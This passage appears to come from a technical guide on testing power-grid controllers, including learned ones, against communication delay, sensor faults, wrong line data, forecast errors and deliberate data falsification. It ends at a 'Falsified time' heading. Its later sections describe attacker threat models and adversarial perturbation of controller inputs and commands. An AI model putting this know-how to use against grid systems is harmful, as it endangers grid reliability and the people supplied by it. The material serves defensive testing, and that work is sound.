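Phase lag does not matter for the five-minute congestion controller, because a power swing has died out or done its damage long before the controller acts. However, a line can trip and the controller can then calculate its next action for the grid as it was before the trip.

Suppose the three-line grid carries 500 MW after a redispatch that lowered the transfer by 25 MW. Line A trips 40 seconds before the controller's next run, but the latest state estimate available to that run predates the trip. The estimate shows 200 MW on A, 200 MW on B and 100 MW on C. The controller correctly calculates that the grid can securely carry 525 MW with all three lines in service, and proposes ending the redispatch. With A out, a 525 MW transfer loads B to its 350 MW rating. If B also trips, C has to carry all 525 MW, 175% of its rating. With current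 data, the controller would have started reducing the transfer to 300 MW, the most that C can carry alone.

The operating domain's 90-second limit on data age doesn't prevent this error. By the delay budget's figures, the measurements behind the latest estimate are between 6 and 70 seconds old, so they are always within the limit. If the controller's clock and the estimator's clock are unrelated, the average age is 38 seconds. The next run then has a 13% chance (38/300) of missing a line that trips at a random moment in the 300-second cycle, and the loss can take just over six minutes to appear in the controller's data.

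Two simple remedies need testing. Developers can start each controller run as soon as a new estimate is ready, which cuts the estimate's average age to 8 seconds and the chance of missing the trip to about 3%. They can also make the controller reject any estimate older than the latest breaker alarm, because alarms arrive within seconds. Testers can check both remedies by extending the mid-cycle outages from the topology tests to the whole cycle, for instance with 30 test runs that each trip the line ten seconds later than the last. A simulator that always trips lines at the start of a five-minute step and then gives the controller exact data will never produce the error.

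### Late, missing and repeated messages

A constant delay is the easiest fault to simulate, but real links fail in several ways.

| Fault | What happens to the messages | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | All arrive equally late | Constant phase lag |
| Jitter | The delay varies from one message to the next | The controller compares readings from different moments |
| Packet loss | Some never arrive | The controller reuses an old value |
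| Reordering | A newer message overtakes an older one | The controller replaces new data with old |
| Link loss | Nothing arrives for seconds or hours | The controller keeps acting on a frozen picture |

Jitter of a few milliseconds can distort a controller's commands. The Pacific controller runs 60 times a second and reuses the previous packet when a new one hasn't arrived in time. It calculates frequency from the change in voltage angle between readings. Suppose the angle between north and south is growing by 3.6 degrees a second, which corresponds to a frequency difference of 10 millihertz and, at 9 MW per millihertz, a command of 90 MW. A repeated reading shows no change, and the next reading contains two steps' worth of change. If the software assumed evenly spaced readings and did no filtering, the command would go from 90 MW to 0, then to 180 MW, and back to 90 MW. A test with a constant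 82 ms delay would not reveal this problem.

Commands and their confirmations can also get lost. Suppose the 118-bus controller tells a power plant to raise its output by 75 MW, the plant obeys, and its confirmation disappears. If the controller sends the command again, the plant's output rises by a total of 150 MW. Repeating the command would have done no harm if it had specified the target output instead of the change. Testers should drop commands and confirmations separately, because the controller can't distinguish between the two faults.

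### Finding the delay margin

A delay test for either type of controller can follow the same five steps.

1. Measure the delay of every message on the links the controller will use, for several weeks and including at least one disturbance.
2. Replay the recorded delays in a closed-loop test, keeping messages that were late together late together.
3. Increase the delays until the controller misses a pass mark. Stretch the whole recording in one series of runs and add a constant in another, since a controller may tolerate one better than the other.
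4. Report the delay margin next to the largest delay measured, with the criterion, the topology and the loading.
5. Stop the data altogether, then restore them.

The Pacific measurements show why an average from the first step is not enough. At the start of each minute, the PMUs send an extra configuration message, and the delay between measurement and arrival jumps from about 60 ms to as much as 88 ms. This affects roughly one reading in 3,600, so a summary that stopped at the 99.9th percentile could omit it, although it happens 1,440 times a day. The controller's clock also runs slightly faster than the PMUs' clocks. This drift makes the waiting time inside the controller rise and fall over about 14 minutes, with peaks in its distribution at 8 and 15 ms. In a conference talk of the same title, Wilches-Bernal (2017) said the team had expected more uniform delays that would fit standard probability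 functions.

The correlations matter because a controller with several sources can often work without one of them. The Pacific controller chooses among pairs of readings from eight PMUs. Around the start of one minute in the recording, seven of the eight sent nothing for one or two controller cycles, and the eighth was irregular. A test that drew each PMU's delay independently from the measured distribution would almost never produce such a gap, so the backup readings would look more useful than they are.

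A margin from the third or fourth step means little unless the grid condition is reported with it. The western grid has separate north–south swings near 0.25 and 0.4 Hz when Alberta is connected, and they merge into one near 0.32 Hz when it isn't. Testers should therefore repeat the search on several topologies and report the smallest margin. For the 118-bus controller, they can also use the result to check the operating domain. If the controller starts to fail with data 80 seconds old, a 90-second limit on data age is too high.

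The last step checks whether the controller detects that its data have stopped, how long that takes, and whether it switches to its fallback. *Open-Loop Testing Results for the Pacific DC Intertie Wide Area Damping Controller* (Pierre, Wilches-Bernal and colleagues, 2017) lists automatic flags for repeated data, dropped data, delay common to all signals, unequal delay between sites and loss of the GPS time signal. Testers can trigger each flag on such a list in turn. Clock errors need particular care because they make old data look fresh, and an attacker could falsify the time signal. Restoring the link also tests the controller, since a queue of old messages may arrive all at once.

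### Simulating the grid and the network together

Recorded delays may not represent those during a severe disturbance, when hundreds of devices send alarms at once. Suppose a substation has a link of 1 megabit per second for all its traffic, and a fault produces 500 event messages of 250 bytes each. These messages total one megabit, so they take one second to send. A PMU reading queued behind half of them arrives half a second late, enough to cancel all the damping of a 0.5 Hz swing. The delay is longest just after the fault, which is also when the swing starts.

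Co-simulation reproduces communication delay and lost messages by running a grid simulator and a communication network simulator side by side. The grid simulator advances by a short step and produces measurements. The network simulator turns them into packets, passes them through its links and queues, and works out whether and when each one arrives. A coordinating program delivers each packet to the controller at its arrival time, and the controller's commands return through the same simulated network. Existing tools include ns-3 for simulating the network and HELICS for keeping the simulators in step.

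The time step of a co-simulation can add delay. If the simulators exchange data every 10 ms, a packet due at 14 ms reaches the controller at 20 ms, which is 6 ms late. This is harmless for a congestion controller but not for a damping controller with a total delay of 82 ms. The network model should also include failures that affect the grid and the communication network together. Many utilities run optical fibre along their transmission towers, so a fallen tower can take out both a line and the data link that would have reported the loss. Two separate models with independent failures would leave out this case. Engineers should also check the co-simulation's traffic figures against measurements from the real network, because the results depend on them.

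### A learned damping controller on the 68-bus system

Kwon, Ye and colleagues (2025) addressed communication delay in an experiment with a learned controller, described in *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They used the IEEE 68-bus system, a simplified model of the New York and New England grids with 16 generators in five areas, and added three converters, electronic devices that can change their power output quickly. Generators and converters received measurements only from their own and neighbouring areas.

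The controller multiplies the measured deviations *x* by a matrix of gains to get the commands *u*. Training changes the gains at random, simulates the 20 seconds after a disturbance, and moves the gains in the direction that lowers the average of *x*ᵀ*x* + *u*ᵀ*u*, the squared deviations plus the squared commands. The new element is a limit on risk, which requires the average squared difference between *x*ᵀ*x* and its expected value to stay below 0.5. Kwon and colleagues reason that a delayed measurement acts like an extra disturbance, so a controller whose results vary little should also cope with delay, without needing to know its length. The average squared difference was 0.48 for the controller trained with the limit and 0.84 for one trained without it.

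The tests used a more detailed generator model and random delays of up to 0.02, 0.06 or 0.10 s. Across 100 scenarios at each setting, the risk limit slightly raised the average cost but clearly reduced its spread and maximum, which is a good trade for safety. The tests also compared the controller with delay compensators, which estimate the delay from timestamps and correct for it, with estimation errors of up to 15% or 30%. In a worst-case scenario with a maximum delay of 0.10 s, the risk-limited controller had the smallest frequency deviations, and the compensator with the 30% error did worse than the one with 15%.

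The comparison is weaker than it looks. A 30% error on a 0.10 s delay leaves 0.03 s uncorrected, which is a lag of 6 degrees for a 0.54 Hz swing, whereas the risk-limited controller operates with the full 19-degree lag. Its advantage at that frequency probably comes from stronger overall damping, not better handling of delay. The evidence is also limited to a plot of the frequency at a single bus.

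The assumption that each link's delay stays fixed throughout a scenario matters more. It leaves out jitter, the spikes at the start of each minute and the slow drift that the Pacific team measured. It also makes the compensators' errors hard to explain, because a compensator can closely estimate a fixed delay by averaging hundreds of timestamps, unless the clocks are wrong. Kwon and colleagues say the method extends to random delays, but these tests don't show it.

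The range of delays tested is also narrow. If the delays are spread evenly between zero and 0.10 s, their average is 0.05 s, less than the shortest total delay on the Pacific line (about 0.069 s). Performance declined gradually as the delay rose to 0.10 s, where the tests stopped, so the delay margin remains unknown. It can't be read from the published damping ratios, because they come from the equations without delay. Even without delay, the best controller's least-damped listed swing, at 1.45 Hz, has a damping ratio of 2.6%, below the 3% mark of the running example. Kwon and colleagues point out that disturbances barely excite these local swings.

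A further test dropped between 2.5% and 10% of packets, and the controller held the last value it had received. The risk-limited version again did better. Each packet had the same independent chance of being lost, whereas real links often lose packets in bursts. At a 5% loss rate, the chance that any given ten packets in a row are all lost, leaving a gap of a tenth of a second, is about one in ten trillion, so this test covers scattered losses but not interruptions.

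### Training controllers to cope with delay

Many learned controllers are trained and tested without communication delay. In *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems*, Nadeem, Bahavarnia and Taha (2025) compared a reinforcement learning controller with one designed using Lyapunov theory, a mathematical method for proving stability. They tested both on 9-bus and 39-bus grids with detailed models of wind farms, solar plants and motors. In both designs, the command at time *t* depends on the state at time *t*, as if measurements from the whole grid arrived instantly. The Lyapunov design's stability guarantee therefore doesn't cover delay. Nadeem and colleagues warn that a policy trained on a simplified grid may be unstable on a detailed one. By the same argument, a policy trained without delay may be unstable on a real communication network.

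Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume the Markov property, which means that the present state and action are enough to determine the probability of each possible next state. Delay breaks this assumption because the controller receives old data instead of the present state, and commands it has already sent may not have taken effect yet. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys the remedies, two of which are simple enough to add to most existing controllers.

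State augmentation adds recent measurements and commands to the controller's input, so the network can learn to estimate the grid's current state from earlier measurements and the commands sent since. If the delay is fixed or has a known upper limit, this approximately restores the Markov property, and ordinary training methods work again. However, training needs more data as the input grows. The 68-bus controller has 64 measured quantities and 19 commands per step of 0.01 s. Covering a delay of 0.10 s takes 11 sets of measurements and 10 sets of commands, which increases the input from 64 numbers to 894.

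Training with random delays, a form of domain randomisation, draws a new delay, jitter or loss rate for each training run and maximises the average reward over all runs. It needs no change to the controller and suits links whose delay is hard to predict. Because it maximises the average, it can leave rare failures uncorrected. If only 1% of the training runs have a half-second delay, a controller that fails in all of them loses about 1% of its reward, so correcting those failures would raise the average very little.

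The survey's comparison table lists "None" under safety guarantees for both methods. Augmentation makes the learning problem well posed, and randomisation improves average results over the delays used in training, but neither gives a delay below which the grid is certain to stay stable. The guarantee in the 68-bus study applies only to the training, not to the grid. With about 90% probability, training settles at a point where small changes in the gains bring no further improvement.

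Alves Neto's survey rates only safe reinforcement learning, which adds explicit limits or a filter on actions, as offering strong guarantees. But it warns that delay can undermine even these guarantees by feeding the filter old data. In the line A example, a filter that checked the proposal against the same outdated estimate would have approved it.

Testers should run the same delay test whatever the training method, and extend it beyond the delays used in training. A controller trained on delays of up to 0.10 s might be tested at 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3 s, and with bursts of lost packets if its training included only scattered losses. The results are hard to compare with published ones because, as Alves Neto notes, there is no standard benchmark for learning under delay and most studies build their own delay model. A test report should include the recorded delays or the exact rule that generated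 them, so that another team can repeat the test on a different controller.

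## Testing sensor faults, missing data and wrong model inputs

Measurements can be wrong even when they arrive on time, because meters age and technicians enter wrong settings. They can also go missing when servers lose their data links. The standard Grid2Op tasks don't include these faults, so testers have to add them.

### What each fault looks like

Suppose line B in the three-line grid carries 240 MW until line A trips, and 400 MW afterwards.

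| Fault | What the controller receives for line B | Why it is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Values scattered around 240 MW, such as 238, 243 and 239 | Each error is small |
| Bias | A steady 225 MW | The value is plausible |
| Drift | 240 MW this month, 239 MW the next, and so on | Each change is smaller than the noise |
| Frozen value | 240 MW, even after A trips | The value was correct when it froze |
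| Dropout | Nothing, or a zero that software has put in the gap | A zero looks like an open line |
| Wrong scale | 210 MW, then 350 MW after A trips | The overloaded line appears to be exactly at its rating |
| Wrong sign | −240 MW | Some lines do reverse direction |
| Lost time synchronisation | A correct flow with the wrong time or, from a PMU, a wrong phase angle | The size of the flow looks right |
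| Loss of the whole SCADA or state-estimation feed | No values, or the last ones repeated | Repeated values make the grid look calm |

Timing errors are most serious for phasor measurement units (PMUs). On a 60-hertz grid, a one-millisecond clock error shifts the measured phase angle by 21.6 degrees. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warns that losing the GPS signal can trigger false alarms or degrade protection, and it is helping utilities test other time sources.

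### How the estimator finds a bad meter

The state estimator catches some of these faults before they reach the controller. Its method of fitting the readings is called weighted least squares. Let *H* be the matrix that converts a grid state into the expected readings, and *W* a diagonal matrix with 1/σ² for each meter. The best-fitting state is

x̂ = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*.

In a full alternating-current model, the readings don't depend linearly on the state, so the software updates *H* and repeats the calculation until the result barely changes.

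The residual *r* = *z* − *H*x̂ is the gap between a reading and its fitted value. Some meters have larger residuals than others even when nothing is wrong, so the software divides each residual by its expected spread, giving the normalised residual |*r*ᵢ|/√Ωᵢᵢ, where Ω = *W*⁻¹ − *H*(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ. If the largest normalised residual exceeds a threshold, commonly 3, the software discards that reading and refits the rest.

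Suppose the three-line grid carries 600 MW, each line has one meter with a usual error of 3 MW, and the meter on B reads 30 MW too low. In the DC approximation, the only unknown is the total transfer, which splits 40% on A, 40% on B and 20% on C. The first fit gives a transfer of 567 MW.

| Line | Reading (MW) | Fitted value (MW) | Residual (MW) | Expected spread (MW) | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
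| A | 240 | 226.7 | 13.3 | 2.24 | 6.0 |
| B | 210 | 226.7 | −16.7 | 2.24 | 7.5 |
| C | 120 | 113.3 | 6.7 | 2.83 | 2.4 |

B has the largest normalised residual, so the software discards its reading. The remaining meters agree on 600 MW, which gives the correct 240 MW for B. A's residual also exceeded the threshold although its meter was accurate, which is why the software removes one reading at a time.

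Now suppose the meter on C is away for repair. The estimator fits 225 MW to both A and B, and both normalised residuals are 7.1. The software can detect that one of the meters is wrong but can't identify which. If it discards the reading from B, it gets the correct 600 MW. If it discards the reading from A, it gets 525 MW, which is exactly the N-1 limit, so the controller would not act even though the true transfer was 75 MW above it.

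When only one meter is left to determine a value, the estimate always fits its reading perfectly, so the test can't detect an error in it. Engineers call such a reading a critical measurement. Testers should list the critical measurements on their grid and inject faults there first.

### Faults that share a cause

Two faults with the same cause can make the test discard the wrong meter. Suppose a technician enters a wrong scale at the western substation, so the meters on A and B both read 12.5% low. The readings are now 210, 210 and 120 MW. The normalised residuals are 1.5, 1.5 and 4.7, so the software discards C, the only accurate meter, and keeps the other two, which give the same estimate of 525 MW.

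Independent Gaussian noise is the easiest fault to simulate, but it is much milder. If three meters each have a typical error of 3 MW, the estimated transfer is typically off by only 5 MW because the errors partly cancel. The shared scaling error put the estimate off by 75 MW and left no residual to reveal it. Noise also averages out over time, and it almost never produces very large errors. Passing a noise test shows that a controller is not oversensitive to small errors, but it is little evidence of how the controller handles other faults.

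Treating faults as independent also makes simultaneous failures look far too rare. If three meters are each down 1% of the time, independently of one another, all three are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If they share a power supply that is down 0.1% of the time, its outages disable all three for almost nine hours a year.

Dajewski (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes such a failure at a real control centre, which began when a GPS clock failed. Staff replaced the clock and forced the control centre's servers to use the new one, which cut off monitoring and control. They later found that the new clock was 1,024 weeks behind, probably because GPS transmits the week as a ten-bit number that restarts every 1,024 weeks. A clock that is wrong by a whole number of weeks still shows the right weekday and time of day, and one of the lessons was to check the date as well.

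*NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), from PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic United States, describes failed links between control centres. In one case, maintenance on a backup power supply knocked out a firewall, and data remained blocked although the encrypted link was active. An alarm that monitored only the link would not have gone off. In another, two servers both acted as the primary, and their databases no longer matched. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced two more cases in June, about a SCADA failover and lost telecommunications.

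### Why faults should pass through the estimator

The easy way to inject a fault is to change the numbers the controller receives. If the real system has an estimator between the sensors and the controller, this can make the test too hard or too easy.

A tester might simulate the single faulty meter on B by subtracting 30 MW from the controller's input, so that the controller receives flows of 240, 210 and 120 MW. The real estimator would have corrected this error, so the controller might fail the test because of an error it would never receive in operation.

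With the shared scaling error, the direct method gives the controller 210, 210 and 120 MW. A good controller could detect that C carries too large a share and stop. The real estimator would discard C's reading and report 210, 210 and 105 MW. These values are consistent, so the controller could not detect the error from them.

An estimator can also fail to find a solution, leaving the controller with an old estimate or none. Testers should therefore corrupt the raw readings and run them through the operator's own estimator, with the same meter list and rejection threshold. The test needs no estimator if the controller reads meters directly.

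### Fault rates from field records

NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers 220 reported losses of energy management system (EMS) functions in control centres, each lasting at least 30 minutes.

| Function lost | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State estimator or real-time contingency analysis | 103 | 47% |
| SCADA | 77 | 35% |
| Remote terminal units | 25 | 11% |
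| Data links between control centres | 13 | 6% |
| Automatic generation control | 2 | 1% |

The median loss lasted about an hour, or 12 steps of the five-minute controller, so a test that removes data for only one or two steps doesn't represent these events. None of the 220 events led to lost generation, lines or customer load. The danger is that a disturbance occurs while the tools are down, as happened in the 2003 blackout in North America.

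NERC also gives causes, which help testers decide which components to fail together. Loss of power supply caused 16 events, and badly configured networks that flooded themselves with traffic caused four complete losses. Communication lines from different vendors can run through a common hub, so a backup line may fail with the main one. Both losses of automatic generation control followed routine software updates. Tests should therefore include faults during maintenance and updates, when some backup equipment may already be out of use.

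These records are a poor source of exact rates. Transmission companies filed 178 of the reports, which averages about one every six years for each of the 341 registered companies. But companies that reported at least one event in a given year averaged 1.6 that year. From April 2019, a revised standard made clear that only complete losses had to be reported, and transmission companies' reports of lost estimators or contingency analysis fell from 40 in 2018 to 10 in 2020. NERC attributes the decline partly to the new rule and partly to better technical support. The recorded durations may also be too high, because companies tended to report the longer partial losses, as NERC (2021) noted in conference slides.

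An operator's own logs are a better starting point, and they cover shorter interruptions and single meters. The estimator's list of discarded readings shows how often the software rejects each meter, but it omits the errors the software missed. Calibration records can reveal some of those, because technicians note how far off a meter was when they checked it. In archived PMU messages, testers can count the status flags that mark invalid data or a lost time signal, and measure how long each episode lasted.

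### Injecting faults and scoring the response

A fault test for the 118-bus controller can follow these steps:

1. Inject each of the eight local faults from the table at each substation, using sizes and durations from the logs. This takes 944 runs for a single grid state.
2. Repeat the faults at critical measurements and around heavily loaded lines, and trip a line while each fault is present.
3. Fail together whatever shares a clock, a power supply, a settings file or a communication hub.
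4. Remove the whole SCADA feed, then the estimator alone, for an hour or more.
5. Compare each run with the same run without the fault, and with the do-nothing controller facing the fault.

Testers should score the controller's action separately from whether it recognised that it should stop. A controller that acts on a false reading may do no harm when the grid is lightly loaded, but the same mistake could cause an overload when the grid is heavily loaded. Stopping is unnecessary if the estimator has already corrected the fault, so a controller that stopped at every discarded reading would pass the safety test but be of little use.

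The operating domain of the 118-bus controller doesn't exclude every fault either. It requires 95% of readings to be present, so if the readings are spread evenly across substations, five substations can send none without breaking this limit. The shared scaling error breaks no limit, because every reading is present and the estimator finds a solution. The pass mark for stopping therefore doesn't apply, and a harmful action counts against the mark for harmful switching.

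Developers can tighten the domain in response, for example by requiring enough working meters near each planned switching action for the estimator to identify a single error there. They could also compare the estimated transfer with a neighbouring operator's readings, provided those don't depend on the same equipment. Each new condition will stop the controller more often, so testers should check how many hours with an overload still fall within the domain.

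### Wrong line data

A controller can go wrong even with perfect measurements if its grid model contains false numbers. Suppose the database lists line C's reactance at 80% of its true value. The three-line grid carries 600 MW, and all three meters are accurate. In the model, C carries 24% of the power instead of 20%, so C's reading has the largest normalised residual (9.1), and the software discards it. The estimator then calculates the transfer as 630 MW.

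The same error raises the calculated N-1 limit from 525 to 569 MW. The controller therefore lowers the transfer by 61 MW instead of the required 75 MW, leaving 539 MW flowing to the city. If A then trips, B carries 359 MW, 103% of its rating. A sign of the error is that the software keeps discarding readings from the same meter, although technicians find nothing wrong with it.

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of noise and wrong line data on a learned controller. Low-voltage grids supply homes and small businesses, and their operators often have few measurements and incomplete records of the cables. The team simulated a future year on the layout of a real German grid, with more solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps, in 35,040 steps of 15 minutes. The controller could observe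 and adjust only 10% of the buses.

The controller works in two stages. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, first uses the available measurements to decide whether any voltage or line loading is outside its limits. If so, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning reduces solar output or consumption, receives new measurements and adjusts again, for a fixed number of steps. The network's reward in training depended on the full simulated grid, but in use the network receives only the measurements.

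For the noise test, the team added zero-mean Gaussian errors to the measurements. At full strength, their standard deviation was half the manufacturer's stated uncertainty range. For the parameter test, the team multiplied each line's resistance, reactance and capacitance by a separate random factor with a standard deviation of 5%. They then trained a controller on this altered grid and tested it on the original one, to simulate developers working from inaccurate records.

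| Test | Reduction in total size of violations | Violations the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measurements and line data | 98.9% | 0.3% |
| Half noise | 98.9% | 0.7% |
| Full noise | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Wrong line data | 79.6% | 9.2% |

With wrong line data, about 20% of the total violation remained, compared with about 1% otherwise. Hoppe and colleagues explain that the altered grid probably made the lowest voltages look higher than they were, so the controller learned to curtail too little. Most of the missed violations were close to the limit, but in one group of cases the controller did not respond to relatively strong ones.

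The team concludes that realistic measurement uncertainty is not the main obstacle to this kind of control. The evidence supports this only for independent noise, because the tests did not include bias, frozen values or shared faults. Any of these could do more damage when the controller sees only a tenth of the buses and has no estimator to check its measurements.

The parameter result is a cause for concern, but the exact figure is uncertain. The two controllers were trained separately and had different network sizes, so some of the gap may come from training. The results table also lists the same average remaining violation for the 79.6% reduction as for a 90.9% reduction in another test, so at least one of these entries must be wrong. The whole effect is unlikely to be a misprint, though, because missed violations also rose sharply.

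Wrong records could also do more harm than this test suggests. Independent errors partly cancel along a cable route. If ten equal sections each have a 5% random error in resistance, the error for the whole route is about 1.6%. But if the records list the wrong cable type for an entire street, all ten sections are wrong in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel. Testers should include such shared errors, along with wrong line ratings, and train or configure the controller on several altered grids, because the errors in any one grid may happen to be harmless.

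### Wrong forecasts

Forecasts are another model input, and day-ahead switching plans such as those from GridOptions depend on them heavily.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the effect of forecast errors. A learned controller drew up switching plans for congested days on a simulated grid with 118 substations, where wind provided about a quarter of the power. The controller treated the forecast as exact. The team then replayed the plans under four outcomes: 10% more wind everywhere, 10% less, and two cases in which wind output rose by 25% in one half of the grid and fell by 25% in the other.

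More than 75% of the switching actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share did much worse than doing nothing and led to overloads that Fuxjäger and colleagues call potentially disastrous. A few actions also failed under the original forecast, but many more failed under the altered outcomes, often with larger overloads. An operator would need to identify the harmful actions in advance, which can't be done from the 75% figure.

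The team describes the analysis as elementary and the four outcomes as arbitrary. Scaling the wind up or down also leaves out timing errors, such as a storm front arriving two hours early. Hoppe and colleagues don't fill this gap in their 2026 low-voltage study, because they leave changing load and generation profiles to future work.

A better test would replay the forecast errors in the operator's archive. For each past day, testers give the controller the forecast available the evening before and run its plan against the weather and demand that followed. This preserves the real timing of errors and their correlation across neighbouring wind farms. Testers should run each plan twice, once unchanged and once with every switching action first simulated on the latest data, to see how many harmful actions this check would stop.

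## Testing deliberate manipulation of data

Tests with random meter faults do not establish an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do by falsifying data. An attacker can wait for a winter evening when two lines are out of service, pick the reading that matters most and change it by the amount that does the most harm.

Suppose the 118-bus controller opens the wrong line only if one particular reading out of 500 is too low during any of ten particular five-minute steps in the year. A test that falsifies a random reading at a random step has about one chance in 5.3 million of picking that reading at one of those steps. A million such tests would have an 83% chance of missing the weakness, but an attacker who knows about it needs only one attempt.

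### Describing the attacker

The claim that a controller is "secure against attack" is as hard to test as the claim that it is "safe", so testers first write down a threat model. They specify what the attacker knows, which signals the attacker can change, by how much and for how long, and which existing checks stay in place. In a white-box model, the attacker knows how the controller works inside. In a black-box model, the attacker can only watch the controller, or send it inputs and see how it responds.

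The table gives three invented threat models for the 118-bus controller.

| | Intruder at one substation | Intruder in the measurement network | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Public information about the grid | The grid model, and the controller's inputs and outputs | A copy of the controller |
| Signals | Readings from that substation | Readings and timestamps from up to 30 substations | Also commands, forecasts and training data |
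| Size of change | Up to 10%, or no data at all | Up to 10%, or no data at all | Any |
| Duration | One hour | One day | Months |
| Checks still working | All | All | Only those the insider cannot reach |

As with faults, testers should send false readings through the operator's own state estimator, because its existing checks can completely change the result. The estimator's residual test removes some false readings but misses errors that are consistent with each other.

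### Designed changes and random noise

Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, ran an early comparison of random and designed errors in a controller's data. Their attacker could observe and query the controller but had no model of the grid. On a switching task, random noise lowered the average reward over 200 test runs from 202 to 169, and changes designed to distort the controller's actions lowered it to 42. Results varied so widely between runs that only the drop to 42 was too large to be chance. The controller was weak even without an attack, lasting an average of only 17.9 steps.

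Voltage control results on a 39-bus grid show that testing with random noise can miss a controller's vulnerability to deliberate manipulation. A controller trained with PPO averaged a reward of −2.9 with exact data, −1.7 with random noise and −15.4 with designed changes of the same 5% size. The average for a conventional controller, which used a simplified grid model, fell only from −1.4 to −2.4 under designed changes.

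### The INESC TEC study

The most detailed test of a switching controller comes from INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, took an existing learned controller for Grid2Op's 14-bus grid and ran 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days. They altered only the data the controller received and left the grid itself untouched. Three programs supplied the false data:

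- The random program imitates faults. At each step it corrupts one more reading with a set probability, between 20% and 100%. One time in five the reading becomes zero, and otherwise the program multiplies it by a random factor. Each fault lasts half an hour on average, so between about one and six readings are wrong at any moment.
- The gradient-based program estimates at every step which small changes would make the controller's best action look least attractive. It can change each value by up to 10%.
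- The learned program trained against the controller by reinforcement learning. It picks its moments, and either makes changes of up to 10% or replaces up to three values with zero or a very large number.

With a 20% chance of a new random fault at each step, the controller survived about 95% as long as it did with exact data. Under the random and gradient-based programs, survival and total reward mostly stayed above 90% of their undisturbed values, except at the highest fault rate. The learned program reduced survival, total reward and reward per action to below 30% of their undisturbed values.

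| | Random, 20% | Random, 100% | Gradient-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions changed per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Similarity of the changed action to the original (1 = identical) | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| Steps from the grid's largest departure from the undisturbed run to its closest later match | 331 | 304 | 452 | 1,057 |

The random and gradient-based tests alone would have led a team to call this controller robust. Reward per action even rose above 120% under the gradient-based program. A controller's resistance to one attack is therefore weak evidence that it will resist others.

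Counting only changed actions would also have understated the danger. The learned program changed 1.6 times as many actions as the random program at its highest rate but did far more harm, presumably because its timing was better. Tjhay and colleagues use the count to measure stability, a property defined in ISO/IEC 24029-2, and rightly report survival as well.

The controller collapsed under the learned program partly because of what the study allowed the attacker to do. The program could change a reading to zero or to a huge number, which operators or simple software checks might notice. The study doesn't separate these changes from the 10% ones, so it's unclear how much of the damage such checks would prevent. The program also had to train on many simulated runs against the controller, so a real attacker would need a model of the grid and a copy of the controller, or something close to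 it.

State estimators can detect some changes of 10% or less, although the 10% cap is based on a claim in earlier research that they cannot. In the three-line example, a single reading on line B that is 10% too low has a normalised residual of 6, twice the usual threshold, so the estimator discards it. The study had no estimator between the false data and the controller.

Tjhay and colleagues leave pass marks to future work and want to set them with the people who make the decisions. Their results therefore reveal weaknesses in one controller on a small grid, but don't establish whether it would be acceptable in use. The scripted attacks in the Grid2Op benchmarks don't test data manipulation, because they disconnect lines and leave the data accurate. Van der Sar and colleagues found that controllers struggle with these attacks too.

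### Training a controller to withstand attacks

Developers can include falsified data in training, which is called adversarial training. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tried this on a learned voltage controller for a 123-bus distribution grid. Their attacker had full access to the controller and could shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal value, twice the permitted voltage deviation of 5% in either direction.

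The tests used two attacks, one that changes the readings in a single step and one that refines its changes over 20 steps. The table shows their effect on an ordinary controller over 50 simulated days.

| | No attack | Single-step attack | Refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −7.1 | −23.3 | −20.0 |
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |

The single-step attack resulted in a lower reward, although the refined attack caused 81% more violations. A tester who searched for the attack with the lowest reward would have picked the less dangerous one. Testers should search for attacks that cause the hazards in the test plan, such as overloads and voltage violations.

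Adversarial training worked well within these limits. A controller trained against the refined attack had no violations under either attack. One trained against the single-step attack had none under that attack but 257 under the refined one, so its protection did not fully extend to the stronger attack. Neither controller was tested against a learned attacker or larger changes than in training, so it is unknown whether the protection extends to those cases.

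Related evidence comes from software that defends measurements instead of controlling the grid. *ROAM* (2026) trained this kind of software for grids of 14, 57 and 118 buses, then ran it against a fully trained attacker. In the worst-affected cases, one performance measure was 2.6 times worse than in the standard evaluation on the 14-bus grid and 1.9 times worse on the 57-bus grid.

### False commands

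An attacker may also send commands to the equipment, or alter the controller's commands before they arrive. Tjhay and colleagues left out such attacks, partly because the systems that carry commands have high security standards.

Suppose the three-line grid carries 600 MW and the controller orders redispatch to lower the transfer by 75 MW, but an attacker falsifies the command so that it raises the transfer by 75 MW. The flow on line B then rises from 240 to 270 MW instead of falling to 210. A controller that compares the expected effect of a command with the measured effect can stop at this point. Without that check, a controller that orders a further reduction could push the transfer to 750 MW if the attacker reverses that command too. Losing line A would then load line B to 143% of its rating.

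Testers should count how many commands the controller sends before it stops. They should repeat the test with the measurements falsified as well, so that a command appears to have worked. The controller can detect this only if it has a reading that the attacker cannot change, perhaps from a neighbouring operator.

### Falsified time

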